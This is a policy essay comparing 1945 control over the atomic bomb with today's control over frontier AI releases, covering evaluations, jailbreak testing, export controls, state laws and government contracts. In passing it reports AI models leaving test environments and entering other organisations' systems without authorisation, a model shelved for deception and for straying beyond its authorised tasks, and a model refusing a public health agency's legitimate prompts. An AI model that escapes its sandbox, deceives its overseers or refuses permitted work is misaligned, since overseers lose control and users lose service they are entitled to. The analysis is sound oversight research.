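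Compton took the report to Stimson's office on 12 June, with a covering note objecting that it neglected the lives the bomb might save. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) finds it unclear whether Stimson ever saw the scientists' report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the text, later spoke of a "soundproof wall" around the scientists. Military censors inked over parts of every copy. A censor also changed a statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" so that it referred to considerations of military tactics.

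The Scientific Panel gave the opposite advice on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told the Interim Committee that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, in the hope of outlawing the weapon. Others stressed that immediate use could save American lives, and thought it would also improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel leaned towards the second group. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and so saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

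The Panel's conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because its two-page memo only compares a technical demonstration with a military attack. It does not discuss offering Japan different surrender terms, or waiting. The four physicists also said they had no special competence in political, social or military problems, and Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that they had known almost nothing about Japan's military situation. They were much better placed to judge how impressive a test explosion would look than what would make Japan surrender.

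The Panel also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could cooperate to make it improve international relations. On 21 June the Interim Committee endorsed the Panel's view on military use, according to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. On informing other countries, it suggested only that Truman mention a new weapon to the Soviet leaders at Potsdam. Truman did so on 24 July, but told Stalin nothing about how it worked or how to control it.

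In July, Compton had Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, poll its scientists. The question, as Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists* gives it, was which of five procedures came closest to their own choice for using "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. Section chiefs showed the question to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

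| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapons in the most effective military way to bring prompt surrender at the least cost in American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
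| Demonstrate the weapons publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite this result as support. Gizmodo's *Take the same ethics poll* notes that 87% chose a procedure that allowed full military use in the end. But 83% chose one that began with some kind of demonstration. The most popular answer was also the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean dropping a bomb on an empty bay or on a naval base full of people. Compton, a member of the Panel that had advised direct military use in June, told the army that this answer matched his own preference. The poll covered only Chicago, and about 100 of the 250 or so scientists there did not vote.

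Leo Szilard, one of the first to see that a bomb was possible, tried to go straight to the president. In the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. He sent it to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a letter urging them to take a moral stand. Edward Teller wrote back from Los Alamos that working out the bomb did not give scientists the responsibility of having a voice in how it was used. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser on 4 July to ask how to counter Szilard and his allies.

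The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was milder. In it, dated 17 July, Szilard and 69 others at Chicago conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities first. The Allies published terms on 26 July, without mentioning the bomb, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. But Handy had signed the bombing order the day before the terms were published.

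Szilard gave the petition to Compton to send through official channels. It went to Groves's deputy, then to Groves, and reached Stimson's office on 1 August. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", noting when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation.

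### Why advice did not become control

The army owned what the scientists and contractors produced. Szilard began his petition by acknowledging that the scientists' work had put atomic bombs "in the hands of the Army", and the Scientific Panel wrote that scientists had no proprietary rights in atomic energy. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar.

Secrecy also divided the relevant information among different groups. The Chicago scientists understood the likely arms race but knew little about plans for invading Japan or the state of diplomacy. The British chiefs of staff had the military knowledge but hardly knew of the bomb. Truman could in principle see everything, but his first full briefing, on 25 April, allowed no more than 45 minutes for a 23-page report and a shorter memo from Stimson. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who study this period for lessons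 about AI, think secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate. The events of 1945 support this view, since hardly anyone who heard the Franck committee's argument could compare it with the military alternatives.

Nor could any of the critics stop the next step by withholding their work. By June 1945 the Chicago laboratory had done most of its part, and the bombs were being built at Los Alamos. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the work went on without him. Scientists had more to withhold at the start. Around 1939 Szilard urged physicists not to publish their fission results, which were theirs to withhold. Even then, according to a study by Grace included in Hatz's review, he had at best limited or ambiguous success.

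The advice also came late. The Target Committee had a list of cities by 11 May, and the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb without warning by 1 June. Franck's committee finished on 11 June, and the petition is dated the day after the Trinity test. By then, accepting their advice would have meant reversing a plan. But Bohr's failure shows that timing was only part of the problem. He was more than a year early and met both leaders, but neither had to act on what he told them.

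The scientists' division probably mattered less. It helped officials, who could cite four famous physicists in favour of military use. But a unanimous petition would still have gone up the chain of command, through Groves, to the same people.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The scientists did much better with Congress. The Interim Committee also had to propose a law on atomic energy, which two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted. Both attended the meeting of 19 July 1945 recorded in Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945). Their draft became the May-Johnson bill, which reached Congress in October. The bill proposed a part-time commission with broad powers over research, allowed serving military officers to sit on it, and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. The House Military Affairs Committee held only one day of hearings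 on it.

Many of the project's younger scientists feared that the army would go on running their field in peacetime, and they could now say so in public. They formed associations at the laboratories, joined them into a national federation, opened an office in Washington and explained nuclear physics to congressmen and reporters. Their protests led to a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified against the bill. The scientists were divided again, because Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly.

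Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another that would create a full-time civilian commission. The new bill ran into trouble in February 1946, when news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board a large role in the commission's work. After a public campaign that the scientists helped lead, he accepted a committee limited to military applications. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over from the army at the start of 1947.

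The scientists won civilian management of atomic energy but not the open research many of them wanted. The act imposed strict secrecy and allowed the death penalty for the worst offences. It also let the president direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces, which left room for a long dispute over their custody. The secrecy rules also cut Britain off from most American atomic information. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent under the Quebec Agreement.

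Other people also wanted civilian control, so the act doesn't prove what the scientists could have done alone. Still, they had advantages they had lacked in 1945. The decision was still open, and the army could not make it without votes in both houses of Congress. Members needed someone to explain the subject to them, and the scientists could go to the newspapers if a committee ignored them.

### A checklist for locating authority

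Organisation charts are a poor guide to who controls a project. On paper the Interim Committee was the body for advice on the bomb, but Groves drafted the order and Stimson saved Kyoto. Four questions do better:

1. Who possesses it? Find out who physically holds the technology and could hand it over tomorrow. In July 1945 this was the army.
2. Who can refuse, and make the refusal stick? Look for someone whose "no" would halt the work, even if others could carry on without their help. Stimson could refuse to bomb Kyoto. Rotblat could refuse only his own labour.
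3. Who must be asked? Look for a law or contract that requires consent, then check who gives it and what they know. Britain had such a right, and Churchill exercised it for a government that was mostly uninformed.
4. Who can stop it once it has begun? Read the order or contract to see what happens if nobody acts. Under the July order, the bombing would go on.

The answers can change quickly, as they did between 25 July and 10 August, so it is worth asking again at each stage.

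Unlike the physicists, a frontier developer owns what it built and, unless it has released the weights, has the only authorised copies. It also has other customers, so it can turn one away and stay in business, as Anthropic did when it refused contract terms from the Department of War. But this withholds only its own model, and a government may be able to buy a similar one from a competitor.

California's law requires developers to publish and report certain things, but not to ask the state's permission before releasing a model. Any duty to get consent is more likely to be in a contract with an investor, a cloud provider or a customer. A developer can usually cut off access to a model it hosts, but may not be able to stop one that runs on a customer's secure network.

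A developer's employees are in a weaker position than the company. A safety researcher can argue, resign or speak to the press as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but does not own the weights. Someone judging a company's internal arrangements should therefore ask the four questions about named people inside it. If the chief executive can release a model over the safety team's written objection, the team has the same kind of authority as the Franck committee.

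## Deciding whether to release a model

A developer releasing a frontier model tests what the model can do, compares the results with a risk threshold, chooses who gets access, approves the release and monitors what happens afterwards. The developer's own staff make nearly all the choices, but outsiders have some influence at every step.

| Step | Who decides | How outsiders can intervene |
|---|---|---|
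| Capability tests | The developer's researchers | Government institutes and private evaluators can run their own tests if the developer gives them access |
| Risk threshold | The developer, in a policy it writes | California can fine a large developer that breaks its own policy |
| Choice of access | Senior managers | Officials can ask for a limited release, and the US government has used export controls |
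| Sign-off | Usually the chief executive | The company's board may be able to overrule the decision |
| Monitoring | The developer's safety and security staff | Regulators receive incident reports, and the European Commission can demand a withdrawal |

### Tests and thresholds

Evaluators try to find out what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers, does this partly by having them attack simulated company networks. On 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, without help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168. No model had beaten even the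 institute's small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of what someone with an unrestricted copy could do to an undefended network. It is weak evidence of how far an ordinary customer would get, because that depends on how well the safeguards work.

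In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also evaluates models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions with the center before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

A risk threshold is a level of capability at which a developer promises to take extra precautions. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the UK institute thinks its own result supports that rating. Both models are still on the market, because the framework allows the release of even a "Critical" model if OpenAI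 judges its safeguards sufficient.

The 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The provision is understandable, since one company's caution achieves less once a similar model is available elsewhere, but the least careful developer can then lower the standard for the others.

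### Choosing who gets access

A developer can keep a model to itself, give it to selected users, offer it to everyone with safeguards, or publish the weights. It can reverse any of these choices except publishing. A cautious developer therefore has good reason to start with a few users and add more as it learns about the risks.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

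The head start helps only if defenders can repair their software in time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Slow repairs could use up most of the time before open-weight models catch up.

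On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted. The difference between them depends on Fable 5's safeguards resisting "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

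Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the company prepared for such attacks. The US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it kept customer data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks.

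Developers had chosen the early users of such models themselves, but over the summer the US government began to take part. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a developer that released its new models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. The developer was evidently OpenAI, since a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), says the administration asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Two people told CNBC in July that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that it approves releases. Even without formal approvals, a company has reason to treat a government request as binding if the government can punish a refusal.

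### Signing off the release

Someone with authority then has to accept the evidence and the remaining risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. An October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general also allows a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to halt a release that the company's thresholds would allow.

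OpenAI has stopped at least one release. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI's next model by weeks. A company might find it much harder to stop a release if it had no replacement coming.

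Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI replied that it had not, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that in both accounts senior staff in existing teams handle separate risks. The dispute is over whether that amounts to disbanding the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

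A release decision needs someone who sees all the risks together and can refuse. Jain appears to have seen all the risks, and the GPT-6.1 decision came after the reorganisation, but this doesn't show whether Jain could have stopped the model if Sam Altman had wanted to release it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

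### Monitoring

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before any release. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Developers would miss incidents like these if they started monitoring only on release day, so they need someone to approve risky tests and internal use as well as releases.

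Outside reviewers can check whether a developer's monitoring is as good as the developer claims. In October METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

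METR could agree that a model is safe but reject the developer's argument for it, because a model can be safe only because it is too weak to do much damage. That reason will no longer hold as models improve. Reviewers need to see confidential evidence to notice a flawed argument, but METR has no power to delay a model's release if the developer ignores its criticism.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

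The US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

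The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, which he compared to making a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". According to S&P Global, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told members of Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

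Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood the jailbreak as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If this account is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes the order look less like a general safety standard. But the public can't settle the question without seeing the government's evaluation.

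On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions. Anthropic described them to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and address security risks. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and these concessions may outlast the order.

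The government could act within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies. The same letter would have had little effect on a model that people had already downloaded. The order's legality is much less clear. US export law covers the transfer of "technology", including its release to a foreign national inside the country, but users of Fable 5 never receive its weights or code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software without such a transfer is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

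Commerce could reply that access amounts to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not apply to finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers a more promising argument, that the model's answers are themselves technology if they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, even though the letter applied to every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the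 controls a week later.

### What the law requires

Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump signed an executive order that promised a voluntary process, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The section setting out this process states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order also leaves the government's existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used such powers against Fable 5.

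The resulting framework was still confidential in September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them, since smaller developers can hardly prepare for a review without seeing its standards.

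State laws mostly require disclosure:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

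None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing their thresholds and how they review risks before deployment. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company publishes it. But the company writes the promise and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation. A fine of that size is very little for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May.

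The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives regulators stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

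So some governments can block or reverse a release, though none can do so everywhere. The Commission can act within the European market, but developers do not need its approval in advance. China has something closer to a licence. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. These rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to people in China. The United States has no general law for blocking a release, but in June it showed that it could use a contested export power to withdraw a hosted model worldwide.

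### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have independent board members oversee the results.

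The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The original text had no deadlines. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began a 120-day term in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed on deadlines with the six companies. Each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

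Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. A company could therefore meet every December deadline without an auditor having examined any model. The Accord would affect releases much more if the companies agreed not to launch a model while an auditor's serious objection was unresolved.

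### One chief executive and sole authority

Gibbons likens a chief executive's decision to release a model to the US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. She argues that in both cases one person can make a choice that could eventually harm millions. She acknowledges that the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse the model, but still sees the comparison as a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. She notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide on a launch.

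The comparison supports requiring a second party's approval, perhaps more strongly for AI than for nuclear weapons. The usual defence of sole authority is that a president under missile attack might have only minutes to respond. A chief executive deciding whether to release a model has time to consult the board or an outside evaluator, though the company may lose sales if a rival releases first.

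A decision to release a model can also be easier to stop or reverse than a launch order. A president's order is meant to take effect at once, and nobody can recall a missile. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, and OpenAI's board can overrule its management. A chief executive who publishes a model's weights is closer to the president's position, because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

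The US also has only one president, whereas several chief executives can each release a dangerous model. Requiring a second signature at OpenAI would not stop another company from releasing one. Any rule for release therefore has to account for many developers deciding separately.

### When several developers decide separately

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for the group. Each acts only if they think the action would do more good than harm. Even if most of them correctly decide not to act, the most optimistic person may overestimate the action's value and take it, which affects everyone. The more people who can act, the more likely such a mistake becomes.

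Take a model that would be dangerous to release. Each of *n* developers can build it, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. One developer gets the decision right with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, all of them get it right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases the model is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.1, each developer is right nine times out of ten. With five developers, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. To keep that chance at 10%, each developer could be wrong only about 2% of the time if there are five, or about 0.5% if there are twenty.

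Independent errors are an extreme assumption, since developers use similar tests and often the same outside evaluators. If they always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. The middle column below assumes that they share one verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise.

| Developers | Independent errors | Shared verdict half the time | Always the same verdict |
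|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

When developers share errors, it is less likely that any of them releases the model, but more likely that all of them do. If five developers err independently, the chance that all of them release it is 1 in 100,000. If they always reach the same verdict, the chance is 1 in 10. A flawed test is therefore dangerous when the whole industry trusts it, because no developer is left to notice the mistake.

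Sharing evidence can also improve each developer's judgement. If pooled test results cut each developer's error rate from 10% to 2%, the chance that at least one of five developers releases the dangerous model falls from 41% to about 10%, even if their remaining errors are independent. The simplest way to get this benefit is for a developer that finds a serious danger to tell its rivals before they release similar models. Developers could go further and decide jointly. If a release needed three of the five to judge the model safe, independent errors would let the dangerous model through less than 1% of the time.

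Bostrom and colleagues recommend something close to this. People in such a situation should talk to each other, give weight to others' restraint, or defer to a group decision. In 1939 Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret failed partly because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Like Joliot's group, a developer today can release model weights without persuading anyone else.

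The same arithmetic is a reason not to give many bodies a veto. Suppose a model is safe and useful, and each of five regulators has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If any one of them can block it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Deciding by majority avoids both problems better than letting any one body release a model or letting any one body block it.

Real developers also differ from the ones in the calculation. They earn money from releases, which probably makes them more likely to judge a model safe. But a single mistaken release does less damage if the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it, so the calculation fits open-weight releases best.

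### Licensing models like reactors

A licence would replace many separate judgements with one. In the United States, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must first convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it can do so without endangering the public. The company has the burden of proof and submits a detailed safety analysis, which the commission's staff and an independent committee of experts review. Members of the public who would be affected can ask for a hearing. The commission can also order a licensed reactor to shut down.

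This system works only if the regulator has legal authority over the operator, which Congress could provide for AI by passing a law. The reactor must also remain much the same after the licence is granted. A hosted model meets this condition if the developer has to report major changes, but an open-weight model does not, because anyone can alter it.

The hardest condition to meet is an agreed way of showing that something is safe. Engineers can calculate how often pumps and valves are likely to fail, and use that to estimate how often a reactor core might be damaged. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for an AI model. METR judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate even though it thought the risk was probably low. A regulator that applied the reactor standard strictly might have had to refuse the models METR assessed. Supporters of strict licensing would say this is why the burden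 of proof should be on the developer. But the regulator would also be keeping many models that were in fact safe from people who would have benefited from them.

Another difficulty is that a review as slow as a reactor's would finish long after the model was out of date. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, in November.

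A government should therefore adapt reactor licensing for AI rather than copy it. It could require developers to submit a safety argument for models above a stated level of capability, and let an independent evaluator see the confidential evidence. It could then have a fixed period, perhaps the 30 days in Trump's executive order, to block the release. It would have to publish its grounds, and the developer could challenge them in court. Amodei has called for a similar government power, based on outside assessment and protected against political favouritism. His company would have to obey the rule, but it could benefit if smaller competitors found the reviews too expensive.

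The law would also have to settle what happens if the government does not answer in time. The release goes ahead under the present voluntary process, but would have to wait under rules like those for licensing reactors. Releasing a hosted model without an answer is reasonable if officials can still order its withdrawal. An open-weight release should wait, because a later order could not recover copies already downloaded.

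## Setting conditions when selling to a government

A government that buys an AI model also writes the laws that apply to the sale, can keep its use of the model secret, and can punish a supplier that displeases it. A supplier that wants to rule out certain uses therefore has to work out before delivery which of its limits will still hold afterwards.

### Which limits survive delivery

A supplier can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse certain tasks, monitor what the customer does, withhold newer versions, or end the sale. These methods work well together when the supplier hosts the model, because the supplier can then watch for breaches and close the customer's account.

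Most of this stops working on a classified network, which a government uses for secret information and keeps separate from the public internet. The best public description of this problem comes from the lawsuits between Anthropic and the Department of War. Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputes that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Anthropic also cannot see what users ask. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring system cannot block an answer. The court therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual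 limit".

| Means | Customer using the model online | Customer on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The supplier can detect many breaches and respond | The terms still bind the customer, but the supplier will rarely learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | The supplier can adjust them at any time | They work, but the supplier can change them only by delivering a new model |
| Monitoring | The supplier can see misuse and block it | The supplier may have no access to the records |
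| Withholding new versions | Rarely necessary | The old model keeps running but falls behind competing models |
| Ending the sale | Takes effect at once | Stops future deliveries, while the customer decides when to remove its copy |

Of these measures, only trained refusals can stop a particular use even if the supplier doesn't know about it. But they are crude, because a model has information only about the task it is given. A request to summarise one person's movements looks much the same in a criminal investigation as in a programme that tracks millions of people. Refusals also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

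Withholding new versions takes longer to have an effect but may matter more. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it trains a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The department decides whether to install a new model, but it depends on Anthropic to supply one.

### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The defence department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States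 Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) describes autonomous warfare as warfare in which Claude could identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

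Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows uses that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still do serious harm. As models improved, the objection to autonomous warfare would weaken, but the objection to surveillance would probably grow stronger.

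On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's policy forbids it.

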